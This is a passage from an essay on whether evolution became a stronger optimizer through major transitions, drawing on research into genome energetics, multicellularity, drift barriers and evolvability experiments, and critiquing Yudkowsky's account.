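Before the genetic code, the same kind of molecule had to store information and catalyse reactions. Having more kinds of base would make it a better catalyst, but the bases would be easier to confuse during copying. Szathmáry concludes that such a system does best with a modest number of bases. The genetic code removed this conflict by letting genes keep four bases while proteins, which never had to serve as templates, used twenty amino acids. A cell with an RNA genome and coded proteins would also have this division of labour, though Yudkowsky credits it to DNA.

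The genetic code enlarged the search space only in the sense that it changed what heritable sequences could make. The number of heritable sequences did not increase, because a protein of 100 amino acids needs a gene of 300 bases, and there are about 10<sup>180</sup> such genes but only about 10<sup>130</sup> such proteins. The code also changed the effects of mutations. Several three-base words stand for the same amino acid, so about a quarter of single-base changes in a gene leave the protein unchanged. In Eigen's formula, this alone raises the maximum length by about a third.

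A shared code also allows an innovation in one lineage to work in another, because a transferred gene makes the same protein there. Szathmáry argues that such transfers helped to expand the code. If cells with partly different codes exchanged genes, amino acids from both codes would soon appear throughout their proteins, including the enzymes that carry out the coding. Neither code could then be removed without breaking those proteins. He also argues that widespread gene transfer must have come after chromosomes, because it would have spread parasites before genes were linked on chromosomes.

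Why coding began is still unclear. The first steps needed some immediate advantage. Short, uncoded chains of amino acids might have helped ribozymes work. But Higgs reports that when researchers selected ribozymes in the presence of such chains, unmodified chains increased the ribozymes' activity no more than threefold. He rates current understanding of this transition as weak.

### Fidelity, reachable designs and selection

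Eigen's formula suggests how replicators could have escaped the vicious circle gradually. A ribozyme that made half as many errors could maintain a genome twice as long, with room to encode a still better copier. Proteins eventually made copying much more accurate. The ribozyme QT45 gets about one base in 17 wrong, while mammals miscopy about one in 10<sup>8</sup> per generation. Of the four steps in the table, only the origin of replicators started all three components of search at once. Each later step improved some of them, and cells and chromosomes weakened selection on individual genes.

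| Step | Copying fidelity | Reachable designs | Strength of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replicators | Began, at a low level | Variants of whatever already replicated, in addition to what chance could form | Began |
| Protocells | No direct change | Combinations of several genes that would otherwise displace one another | Rose among cells, fell among genes within a cell |
| Chromosomes | No direct change, but longer molecules required more of it | Larger sets of genes and more specialised enzymes | Rose for whole cells, fell for single genes |
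| Genetic code | Rose later, as protein enzymes took over copying | Proteins, from about the same number of heritable sequences | No direct change |

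## Did complex cells and multicellular bodies make evolution a stronger optimizer?

For almost half of life's history, every organism was a prokaryote. All living eukaryotes, from amoebae to oak trees, descend from one later ancestor, and biologists know of no other prokaryotes that gave rise to anything as complex. One explanation for this rarity is that prokaryotes lacked the energy to run larger genomes. Another is that evolution could no longer find better proteins by making them longer. If either is right, the eukaryotic cell removed an obstacle to evolution's search.

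### How much energy does a gene need?

Lane and Martin (2010), in *The energetics of genome complexity*, argue that a lack of energy kept prokaryotes from becoming as complex as eukaryotes. Nearly every trait typical of eukaryotes also occurs in some prokaryote, including internal membranes, giant size and smaller cells living inside the cell. But prokaryotes rarely have more than one of these traits at a time, and Lane and Martin think they lack the energy to make the proteins that several would require.

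Copying DNA takes about 2% of a growing microbe's energy, whereas making proteins takes about 75%. *E. coli* has about 4,400 kinds of protein. If it had ten times as many, and halved the energy it used on the old ones to make the new ones, each new protein would get about a twentieth of the energy each old one used to get. To make every protein in the original amount, it would need nearly ten times as much energy. But bacteria that respire make most of their ATP at the plasma membrane, which encloses the cell, and as a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area. Cells with mitochondria make ATP on internal membranes instead. Mitochondria also kept a few genes of their own, which Lane and Martin think must stay close to those membranes to control the voltage across them.

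Lane and Martin estimate that an average bacterium uses 0.49 picowatts and has 5,000 genes, while an average protozoan (a single-celled eukaryote) uses 2,286 picowatts and has 20,000 genes. The protozoan therefore has about 1,200 times as much power per gene. Their best-known figure, a 200,000-fold advantage, compares the protozoan with an imaginary bacterium of the same size and with as many genes. This figure is hard to defend. They divide the bacterium's power by 50 because its surface-to-volume ratio falls by that factor when its radius grows from 1 to 50 micrometres, but the larger bacterium would also have 2,500 times as much membrane. If power is proportional to membrane area, the larger bacterium would use about 1,200 picowatts and have roughly half the protozoan's power per gene.

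Real giant bacteria are better evidence. *Thiomargarita namibiensis* weighs about as much as the amoeba *Amoeba proteus*, but it has around 10,000 copies of its genome, spread along its plasma membrane. It has about 0.01 femtowatts (thousandths of a picowatt) of power for each copy of a gene, compared with 222 in the amoeba. However, much of the bacterium is a vacuole, a fluid-filled space that adds weight but needs little power.

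Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, looked for the jump in energy that this argument predicts and did not find one. They estimated how much energy it takes to build cells whose volumes range over four orders of magnitude. In billions of ATP molecules, the cost is

27 *V*<sup>0.97</sup>,

where *V* is the cell's volume in cubic micrometres. The cost per unit of volume is nearly constant, and bacteria and eukaryotes fall on the same line. So do their numbers of ribosomes, which make proteins, and of ATP synthases, the enzymes that make ATP. Nor does membrane seem to be scarce, since the 3,018 ATP synthases of an *E. coli* cell cover less than 2% of its surface. Lynch and Marinov add that mitochondrial membranes are themselves expensive, and put the cost of their fats at about 15% of a small eukaryotic cell's growth budget.

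Martin has since disputed how they calculate ATP requirements. In *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* (2025), he points out that they count 23.5 ATP for making an average amino acid, while *E. coli* uses about 0.28. Their figure includes the ATP that the cell could have gained by burning the raw materials instead. In *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* (2026), he adds up the requirements for a whole *E. coli* cell and gets 44 billion ATP per division. Measurements of growing cultures imply that a cell makes only about 10.5 billion. To make 44 billion, it would have to extract about 120 ATP from each glucose molecule, but the practical maximum is about 30.

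Martin is right not to treat these totals as ATP that a cell has to make. But it is reasonable to count forgone ATP as part of the burden a trait places on a cell, because food used to build membranes cannot also be burned for energy. His correction also doesn't affect the counts of ribosomes and ATP synthases. He estimates that the first mitochondria could have doubled the ATP available to their host, much less than the 200,000-fold figure, and only if the host lived in a particular way and acquired certain genes from them. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* (Chiyomaru and Takemoto, 2020) used a larger dataset, allowed for cell size and shared ancestry, and found a smaller difference in energy between prokaryotes and eukaryotes than earlier work had reported.

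The order of events is a further problem for the energy argument. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated duplications in 135 gene families from before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes. They infer that the host cell had an elaborate internal skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus before it acquired mitochondria about 2.2 billion years ago. About 85% of the duplications in genes inherited from archaea predate that acquisition. However, a duplicated gene can take on its present function long after the duplication, so these dates are upper limits on the age of each feature. If the sequence is right, the first steps towards complexity didn't require mitochondria, although later ones may have.

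Both sides accept that adding a gene takes a smaller share of a eukaryote's energy budget than of a prokaryote's. Lynch and Marinov attribute this to the way energy requirements scale with cell size, and Lane and Martin to mitochondria. The difference widens the range of genomes a lineage can sustain, but it does not make selection among them any more effective. Lane (2011), in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, calls the gain in energy "permissive, not prescriptive", and attributes the actual growth of early eukaryotic genomes to a bombardment of genes from the ancestors of mitochondria.

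### Did longer proteins become too hard to find?

Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, describe the emergence of eukaryotes as a crisis in a search. They measured almost 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes and 55 million proteins from 9,913 species, and could match genes with proteins in 6,519 species. In bacteria and archaea, a gene has about three times as many bases as its protein has amino acids, as expected if the gene contains little besides the three bases that specify each amino acid. This ratio holds up to an average gene length of about 1,500 bases. Beyond that, genes keep getting longer but proteins do not. In zebrafish, for example, the average gene has 31,084 bases, but the average protein has 538 amino acids, which take 1,614 bases to specify.

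Most of the extra length consists of introns, stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Muro and colleagues propose that longer proteins became too hard for evolution to find, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with length. In their account, eukaryotes got past this limit by adding noncoding DNA, which helps to regulate genes and lets a cell assemble several proteins from one gene. The researchers compare this to search problems in computer science that get harder as they grow, up to a peak, and then get easier because a different kind of solution becomes available.

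Their evidence for the peak is weaker than it looks. In their model, average gene length grows exponentially with time *t*,

*L* = *L*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*kt*</sup>,

from *L*<sub>0</sub> = 554 bases in the last common ancestor of all living cells, with *k* of about 0.001 per million years. They measure difficulty as *t*/*L*, the time evolution has spent per base. It is highest when *L* is 2.718 times *L*<sub>0</sub>, or about 1,500 bases, which matches the observed threshold. But any quantity that grows exponentially has such a peak. The age of a savings account divided by its balance is also highest when steady interest has multiplied the deposit by 2.718, and the bank isn't searching for anything. The match with the data is still interesting, but it depends on *L*<sub>0</sub>, which the researchers inferred by fitting their model to living genomes.

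The model also dates the first arrival at the threshold to about 2.6 billion years ago, within the period when eukaryotes were taking shape. This test is not very demanding, because by Kay and colleagues' dates that period lasted more than a billion years. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstruct the past from a "photo finish" of living species. They also acknowledge that their model treats evolution as a random walk and leaves out the splitting of species.

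There is also little direct evidence that length made proteins hard to find. Instead of sampling whole sequences, evolution can build a long protein by duplicating and combining parts that already work, which is how genes grow in the model itself. The proteins of living bacteria also seem to average well below the proposed limit of about 500 amino acids. Nevers, Glover and colleagues (2023), in *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life*, report a median protein length of 270 amino acids for bacteria and 353 for eukaryotes (the medians are lower than the averages because a few proteins are very long). Population genetics offers a simpler explanation for the noncoding DNA, that selection in small populations was too weak to remove it.

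### How selection moved from cells to bodies

The eukaryotic cell combined different kinds of organisms, whereas a multicellular body usually consists of the descendants of one cell. These descendants could in principle still compete with each other, and the way a group forms affects this competition. In the earlier example of enzyme-producing bacteria, producing the enzyme lowers a cell's fitness by 0.1, while every cell gains fitness equal to 0.5 times the share of producers around it. Non-producers take over if the whole population is well mixed.

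Suppose instead that *n* cells chosen at random found each group, that a group keeps the same mix of cells while they feed, and that all the groups then mix and form again. A producer is itself one of the founders of its group, so on average its group has a share of producers that is 1/*n* higher than a non-producer's group. Producers therefore spread if

0.5/*n* > 0.1,

which means if fewer than five cells found each group. With a single founder, groups of producers have a fitness of 1.4 and groups of non-producers a fitness of 1. All the heritable differences are then between groups, so selection can only favour the better group. The condition follows from Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, with 1/*n* as the relatedness.

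A life cycle has a bottleneck when it passes through a single cell, such as a fertilised egg. According to West and colleagues, organisms that have to be multicellular have evolved only in lineages whose cells stay together after dividing, such as animals, plants, fungi and brown algae. Lineages whose cells gather from different places, such as slime moulds, have never produced such organisms, even though the gathering cells can be close relatives.

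A bottleneck does not prevent new mutants from arising inside the body. Suppose that one cell division in a million disables a gene that restrains growth. Building a human body of about 30 trillion cells takes about 30 trillion divisions, so about 30 million of them would produce such a mutant. Cancer is natural selection among the cells of a body. It ends when the body dies, except in a few lineages such as the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils. Early in life, many animals also set aside a germ line, the group of cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A mutation in a liver cell can then help or harm the animal but cannot reach its offspring. Plants don't separate these cells early, so a complex body doesn't require it.

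Policing can also restrain competition. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, and immune systems attack some abnormal cells. Clarke thinks that ending selection among the parts usually takes several complex policing mechanisms working together, while West and colleagues conclude that active repression of competition played a relatively minor part in the major transitions. They disagree partly over definitions, since Clarke counts bottlenecks and high relatedness as policing. West and colleagues have the better evidence on how bodies began, because members of a clonal group have little to gain by competing with each other. Policing probably became more important as bodies grew to trillions of cells.

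Specialisation makes it harder for cells to go back to living alone. It is useful when a cell becomes more efficient at a task the more it concentrates on it, or when two tasks interfere with each other. Some cyanobacteria, for example, have separate cells for photosynthesis and for converting nitrogen into ammonia, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would destroy the enzyme that does the conversion. Once cells depend on each other, they no longer evolve as separate lineages, so the 30 trillion cells of a human body count as a single trial for selection on inherited genes.

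### Fewer trials and longer generations

This loss of trials is the strongest argument against the claim that larger organisms made evolution a better optimizer. Selection can reliably favour a trait only if its advantage is large enough to outweigh random drift. Lynch and Marinov put the threshold at 1/*N*<sub>e</sub> for organisms with one copy of each gene and 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>) for those with two, where *N*<sub>e</sub> is the effective population size. Below that threshold, whether a variant spreads depends mostly on chance.

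In a 2009 review, the geneticist Brian Charlesworth listed effective population sizes of 25 million for *E. coli* and 10,400 for humans. The comparison below uses his figures and assumes one generation a day for the bacterium and one every 25 years for humans. The advantages and disadvantages are per copy of the gene.

| | *E. coli* | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest advantage that stands out from drift | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 21,000 |
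| Chance that a mutation with an advantage of one in a million takes over, compared with a neutral one | 50 times as high | 1.02 times as high |
| The same for a disadvantage of one in a million | practically zero | 0.98 times as high |
| Time for a mutation with a 1% advantage to spread from one copy to nearly all, ignoring luck | about 9 years | about 50,000 years |

A mutation that changes fitness by one part in a million is therefore clearly beneficial or harmful in *E. coli* but almost neutral in humans. The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved gives the same ratio, so at an equal cost of selection, information could accumulate about 1,200 times as fast per generation in the bacterium. This ratio compares maximum rates, however, and sexual reproduction brings humans closer to their maximum.

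Lynch calls the point at which drift prevents further improvement the drift barrier, and he uses it to explain mutation rates. Selection favours more accurate copying until the next improvement is too small to overcome drift. Small populations should therefore stop at a higher error rate, and they do. *E. coli* miscopies about 2 bases in 10<sup>10</sup> per generation, and humans about 1.2 in 10<sup>8</sup>, which is 60 times as many. The human errors accumulate over a couple of hundred cell divisions, though, so the rate per division is lower than in *E. coli*. Large bodies need more divisions per generation, and selection has not made each one accurate enough to compensate.

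Humans are a fairly extreme example, since some wild populations of house mice have effective sizes of several hundred thousand. The bacterium's advantage is also much smaller than one would expect from its actual numbers. Roughly 10<sup>20</sup> *E. coli* cells are alive at any time, but their effective population size is a tiny fraction of that. One reason is that they exchange genes only occasionally, so when a successful mutation spreads, most of the genome it arose in spreads with it, eliminating variation in other genes.

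Defenders of the optimization reading can answer that larger bodies made new designs possible. No bacterium can have a wing or a lens that focuses light on thousands of separate receptors, and selection can act on variants of such organs only once bodies can grow them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about multicellular animals. This is a good answer to the view that large animals are simply worse-adapted bacteria. But defenders who give it concede that selection became weaker and slower, and they rely on the new designs to make up for that.

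Weaker selection may even have helped make new designs reachable. Suppose a useless stretch of DNA lowers its carrier's fitness by one ten-millionth. Selection would tend to remove it from *E. coli* but would hardly affect it in humans. Some of the DNA that accumulates this way can later become useful, as some introns and duplicated genes did. Lynch and Marinov suggest that the eukaryotic cell emerged partly by such nonadaptive steps, during a long period when its ancestors' population was very small. Small populations can also drift across shallow valleys in a fitness landscape. Large populations can cross them another way, because one lineage occasionally acquires both necessary mutations before the first has spread. But drift also fixes harmful changes that never lead to anything useful, so we have no reason to expect it to be a good search method overall.

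### Yeast that sinks

Experiments can show how selection on groups begins and how much it can change them. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus, in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the cells settle and moved only those at the bottom to fresh medium. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days clusters dominated all ten populations. The researchers called the clusters snowflake yeast because of their branching shape.

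The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached after division, so each cluster was a clone. When a cluster grew large, part of it broke off and grew into a new one. Ratcliff and colleagues also found that more cells died in clusters that had evolved under stronger selection for settling. Clusters could break at the dead cells, which produced more and smaller offspring. They interpreted this as a simple division of labour. Yeast has multicellular relatives and may have kept some genes from multicellular ancestors, which could have made clusters easier to evolve. But Ratcliff's group later obtained clusters from a single-celled alga without multicellular ancestors.

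In a continuation of the yeast experiment, reported in 2023, G. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues selected daily for large size over 600 rounds, in populations that used oxygen and in others that could not. All five populations that could not use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times as large as the original ones and about 10,000 times as tough. Their cells had become longer, which at first reduced the strain of packing and later let branches tangle. A tangled cluster held together even after many of its connections broke. Yeast that had to compete for scarce oxygen became only about six times as large, presumably because oxygen doesn't reach far into a big cluster. This partly supports the view that oxygen influenced when large bodies evolved, although here low oxygen held back only the yeast that used it.

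In 2025 Kai Tong and colleagues found that the yeast had duplicated its whole genome within the first 50 days, going from two sets of chromosomes to four. The doubled genome persisted in ten populations for the next 950 days, although yeast with four sets usually returns to two in the laboratory. Cells that the researchers artificially gave four sets were larger and longer and formed larger clusters, so the duplication had an immediate benefit. The duplication also made later changes in chromosome number possible, and these contributed to the visible clusters. That later benefit cannot explain why the duplication spread, and whether selection favors evolvability is a separate question.

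These experiments show that selection on groups can build new group traits within a few thousand generations. They also show that as groups get larger, selection has fewer of them to act on. A tube of a billion cells can hold ten million reproducing clusters of 100 cells, but only 2,000 clusters of half a million cells. The populations still evolved, partly because the researchers selected very strongly for one simple trait. Weak selection on many traits at once, which is probably more typical of nature, would have been much less effective among 2,000 groups.

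### When groups and cells part ways

In 2014, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to test whether a group can succeed at the expense of its cells, which snowflake yeast doesn't show clearly. In an unshaken tube, mutants that produce a sticky substance form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Cheats then arise that save resources by not making the substance. They multiply within the mat and eventually make it collapse.

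The researchers treated each mat as an individual that could die or reproduce, and compared two life cycles over ten rounds, each with six days for growth and three for dispersal. In one life cycle, only mat-forming cells could found the next mat, not cheats. In the other, the cheats acted as a primitive germ line. A mat had to produce cheats, which then had to give rise to new mat-forming cells in the next tube. Lines that failed at either step died out, and the researchers replaced them with copies of successful ones.

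When only mat-forming cells reproduced the group, the fitness of cells and groups rose together. When cheats served as the germ line, mats became better at producing new mats, but their cells became less fit. One successful line evolved a genetic switch between the two types of cell. A mutation had disabled a DNA-repair gene, and frequent copying errors in a short run of repeated bases then turned production of the sticky substance off and on.

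This is the clearest laboratory evidence that selection can move from one unit to another, because the success of the mats stopped tracking the success of their cells. Measured by how fast the cells multiplied, evolution would seem to be becoming a weaker optimizer. But the result depended on the experimenters, who decided when mats reproduced and who replaced the ones that died. In nature, something in the environment or in the mats themselves would have to do this before groups could compete as wholes.

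### Speed traded for reach

Selection has built up a great deal of information even in lineages with large bodies. If selection maintains a tenth of the human genome, that part can hold up to about 6 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, whereas the whole genome of *E. coli* can hold at most 9.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>. Both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time, yet ours, in which selection is now weaker and slower, may hold about 65 times as much. These are upper limits, and our ancestors had large populations for much of that time. Still, they suggest that bacteria have accumulated less information because they keep small genomes, not because selection works too slowly in them.

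The evidence suggests that the eukaryotic cell extended evolution's reach by allowing larger genomes that take relatively little energy to maintain. It does not show that selection became better at finding good designs, and biologists still disagree about how much mitochondria contributed to the change. Multicellularity moved most selection from cells to bodies, which meant fewer and slower trials but let selection act on designs that no single cell can have. Calling this an increase in optimization power requires ranking an eye above rapid cell division, and natural selection provides no such ranking, since it has preserved both.

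## Can evolution improve its own way of searching?

Selection can shift from acting on cells to acting on groups of cells, as it did in the bacterial mats. It might also change how variation arises, so that later generations produce useful designs more easily. Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation its evolvability. Yudkowsky's division of life's history into a few epochs depends on evolvability improving only rarely.

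### Benefits that come too late

Yudkowsky argues that a change to how evolution searches dies out unless it also helps its first carriers. To conclude that such changes are rare, he also has to assume that few changes help both immediately and in the long run. In *Life's Story Continues*, he suggests that the early benefit must come "in, say, the next two generations".

The deadline is too strict. A common gene that lowers fitness by 0.1% takes about 700 generations to fall to half its original share, which leaves plenty of time for a benefit to appear. A new mutation has less time, because even a harmless one has about a 98% chance of dying out by luck within 100 generations. But the main weakness is the claim that few changes help both now and later. One commenter on the post replied that long-term benefits are often short-term benefits "writ large". For example, parasites adapt to their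 hosts, so parents whose offspring differ from them may benefit in the next generation.

A trait can also raise evolvability without having spread for that reason. One test is whether it would have spread even if it had no effect on later adaptation. Accurate copying probably would have, because it reduces harmful mutations in offspring, and in that case any effect on evolvability is a by-product.

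### Mutators

A mutator is a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, often by disabling DNA repair. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 carries a mutator that raises the rate a hundredfold. The next useful mutation has about a 1% chance of arising in a mutator cell. If it does, and the population is asexual, the mutator spreads to every cell along with the useful mutation. In a sexual population, recombination would soon separate the two. If they are on different chromosomes, only about one in a thousand copies of the useful mutation would still be with the mutator after ten generations.

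This is a crude form of selection for evolvability, since the mutator spreads only because of the mutations it causes. But selection favours it only for useful mutations that have already happened, and it also produces harmful ones. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* describes both effects in bacteria that infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. High-level antibiotic resistance was associated with mutators, but over longer periods mutators accumulate damage and become worse at competing and at colonising new environments.

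### A gene that learned to switch

A subtler improvement would make useful mutations more common without raising the mutation rate everywhere. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether selection can produce this in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that forms mats using sticky cellulose. Cells that do not make cellulose are called cheats. When cheats grow alone, they use up the oxygen below the surface, which favours cellulose-makers again.

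The researchers kept four groups of eight lineages. Each lineage began as a single cellulose-making cell and had six days to produce a mutant that made no cellulose. One such mutant founded the next tube, where its descendants had three days to produce a cellulose-maker, and the cycle repeated. Because a single cell founded every tube, each switch required a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required type, the researchers declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor from its group.

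| Group | Outcome | Change in mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | One lineage took over | Up 300-fold across the genome |
| B | One lineage took over | Up about 10,000-fold at one site, unchanged elsewhere |
| C | One lineage took over | Up 350-fold across the genome |
| D | All lineages failed at the 48th switch | No successful lineage |

In group B, Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in 84 genes over 80 rounds of switching. One gene eventually accounted for 306 of 520 successful switches. Its enzyme breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so disabling the gene turns cellulose on and repairing it turns cellulose off. In 186 of these switches, the mutation added or removed copies of a sequence of seven bases.

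Cells read a gene three bases at a time, so one extra copy of the seven-base sequence shifts the reading frame and ruins the enzyme. Losing that copy restores the frame, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 bases. Repeated sequences also make the copying machinery slip more often, so each added copy makes the next change more likely.

A long series of mutations made the gene prone to slipping, and each one helped the cell that carried it. The gene acquired 24 mutations before the repeats took over, and every one produced a required switch. Some weakened the enzyme and turned cellulose on. Others turned cellulose off again by making the cell read the gene more often. By the end the cell was reading the gene 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and frequent reading makes slips more likely. The rate of slips had tripled before the first lasting repeat appeared. That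 repeat raised the rate another 150-fold, and with six copies it was more than 10,000 times the original.

Selection among cells could not have refined this switch on its own. A cell that needed to make cellulose did equally well whether it disabled the gene with a repeat or with a mutation that was hard to undo. But lineages with the first repeat were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages that had switched in other ways, though the uncertainty is large (1.8 to 12.9 times). As switching by repeats became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. At those rates, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches rises from 5% to 35%.

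Stricter conditions favoured more repeats. The researchers started 32 new lineages from a cell with one extra copy, cut the population size to a thirtieth, and required a switch every 24 hours. All the lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy failed at the next one. After ten switches the survivors averaged eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

Fast switching also left more time for other improvements. During the six-day phase, 21% of switches by repeats came with an additional mutation, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these extra mutations were useful, and two of them together raised the fitness of cellulose-makers by about 40%.

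A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents the result as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. In the paper, Barnett and colleagues still call natural selection blind, which is more accurate. The repeats gain and lose copies whether or not the cell needs to switch, and they help only because the same two environments keep returning. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules were contrived and that such strict selection among lineages is probably limited in nature. Their best natural parallel is disease-causing bacteria, which must repeatedly evade immune systems and pass through small founding populations, and whose genomes contain many similar repeats.

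### Modules and genotype networks

Evolvability also depends on what mutations do to the organism. Development is modular if a mutation can change one part of the body without disturbing the rest. Suppose four parts each have two useful forms. If the parts can change independently, a lineage can get from any of the 16 combinations to any other in at most four changes. If every mutation affects all four parts, a mutation that improves one will usually damage another.

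Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules to study how such flexibility can evolve. They changed the goal from time to time but always built it from the same subgoals. Populations then adapted quickly even to new combinations of these subgoals, although the simulations did not reward adaptability directly. Genotypes that could meet a new goal with few mutations presumably had fit descendants sooner, much as the bacterial lineages with repeats did.

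A genotype network is a set of genotypes that produce the same trait and are connected by single mutations. A population can spread across the network without losing the trait, which gives it another way to reach new designs. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 variants that differ from it by one amino acid. A population spread over 1,000 equally good versions of the protein may have access to almost 1.9 million such variants. Robustness, meaning that many mutations do no harm, can therefore make more new functions reachable, even though it makes each mutation less likely to have an effect.

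Robustness also has an immediate benefit, but it can be tiny. Suppose one version of a gene tolerates half of all mutations, another tolerates only a third, and the rest are fatal. A gene of 1,000 bases in *E. coli* acquires about two errors per 10 million copies. The more tolerant version then has an advantage of about 3 in 100 million, which is just too small for selection to overcome drift, even in that bacterium. Direct selection for robustness must be stronger where mutation rates are much higher.

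More often, robustness seems to be a by-product of selection for something else. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers selected strongly for yellow in a fluorescent protein, then selected for a new colour. The strong selection for yellow produced proteins that folded better, tolerated more mutations and evolved the new colour faster, although nothing in the first stage rewarded the ability to evolve a new colour.

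### What selection can learn about environments

These cases suggest that evolution can use regularities in past environments. In 2016 Szathmáry and the computer scientist Richard Watson proposed that it does so as learning systems do. A neural network learns by changing the strength of the connections between its units. In a developing organism, genes switch one another on and off, and mutations change the strength of these interactions. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) reports that selection on such mutations is formally equivalent to certain kinds of learning in neural networks. It compares evolvability to a learning system's ability to generalize.

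Suppose selection currently favours having two traits together. A mutation that makes the genes for these traits switch each other on is then immediately beneficial. If the traits remain useful together after the environment changes, the connection remains beneficial. If they are useful together only half the time, the connection is helpful in some environments and harmful in others. The connections that survive therefore reflect which traits selection has favoured together in the past.

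*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such a record helps a population in environments it has never encountered. The simulated organisms had 16 traits in four modules of four, drawn as insect parts such as wings and antennae. A network of genes turned a starting pattern of gene activity into an adult pattern, and fitness depended on how closely the adult pattern matched a target. Mutations changed the starting pattern thousands of times faster than they changed the connections between genes.

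Eight targets were possible, each a different combination of the same modules, but the population was exposed to only three of them. In the basic run the target changed every 20,000 generations, over 9 million generations in all. Kouvaris and colleagues then kept the connections fixed, gave the network random starting patterns, and recorded which adults it produced.

The result depended on how often the environment changed. When the target changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise, made of the most common form of each module, that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. At an intermediate interval of 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and occasionally three new members of the class, but it did not produce all eight members at any interval.

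In the basic run, the match to all eight targets first improved and then got worse, while the match to the three familiar ones kept improving. Machine-learning researchers call this over-fitting. A small calculation shows why. Each pair of traits gets +1 for every target in which both are present or both are absent, and −1 for every target in which they differ.

| | Traits in the same module | Traits in different modules |
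|---|---|---|
| First target | +1 | +1 |
| Second target | +1 | −1 |
| Third target | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | −1 |

Across all eight targets, traits in different modules match as often as they differ, so if each match counts as +1 and each mismatch as −1, the total is zero. Three targets can't give a total of zero, so they always show a link between modules that doesn't exist in the class as a whole. A network that stores this false link is biased towards the combinations it has already encountered.

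Machine-learning researchers have standard remedies for over-fitting, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried three biological counterparts.

- Random noise in the targets postponed over-fitting but did not prevent it.
- A fitness cost that shrank strong connections most kept the network from getting worse, but it still failed to produce the full class.
- A cost that weakened all connections equally made it produce all eight targets.

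The calculation may explain why the third remedy worked best. Subtracting 1 from the size of each total leaves the real link with a strength of 2 and removes the false one, whereas halving both totals leaves the false link at half its strength.

Each change in the connections could spread because it improved the match to the current target or reduced a current cost. Evolvability was therefore a predictable by-product. In a further test, organisms that had evolved with noise or with either cost also adapted to the eight targets faster than those from the basic run.

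This result answers the objection that only foresight could prepare a population for new environments, because past selection in similar environments was enough to prepare the network. It is less clear how often this happens in real populations. The modules in the simulation never changed, and the fitness penalty for connections had to be in the right range; when it was slightly higher, the network learned nothing. Learning theory explains what would make evolution generalise, but we need measurements of real gene networks and environments to find out how often those conditions occur.

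### Evolution as multilevel learning

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, extend the comparison to the whole history of life and even to nonliving matter. They start from the principle that every evolving system reduces a loss function, which in machine learning measures how badly a system is doing. For organisms they define the loss as

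*H* = −*T* log *φ*,

where *φ* is reproductive success and *T*, the "biological temperature", measures how random evolution is. Fitter organisms therefore have a lower loss.

Their other six principles concern how such systems are organised. Variables change at very different speeds, with gaps between the speeds, and the slow ones depend only on a statistical summary of the fast ones. Systems can add or drop variables and copy or eliminate whole units. Information flows from fast variables to slow ones during learning, and back during prediction. An environment may change within seconds and a body respond within hours, while a genome changes over many generations and stores what has worked. Vanchurin and colleagues use the term "multilevel learning" to mean that the same equations apply at every level, but at different speeds.

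Vanchurin and colleagues' account of major transitions begins with conflict between levels, such as the conflict between an animal and its fastest-dividing cells. No state is best for both, and in their theory such conflicts drive the formation of new levels. They note that complex multicellular life evolved many times, and conclude that new levels are a trend rather than a rare accident. However, multicellularity is the most favourable example for this conclusion. Biologists know of only one origin of the eukaryotic cell and one of the genetic code.

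The companion paper, *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* by Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), models a major transition as a phase transition, like the freezing of water. It describes the same system once as a collection of molecules and once as a collection of organisms. Each description has a "grand potential", a quantity that physicists use to find out which state of a system is stable, and the transition happens where the two are equal:

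Ω<sub>molecules</sub> = Ω<sub>organisms</sub>.

For the origin of life, Vanchurin and colleagues propose, as an illustration, relations between the physical and biological quantities that they chose to make the two sides equal. They do not derive a date, a rate or a chemical condition for the transition. For later transitions, they say only that the same scheme should apply.

The paper's most testable formula concerns the number of variables that selection can adapt:

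*K* = *S* log *N*<sub>e</sub> / *b*,

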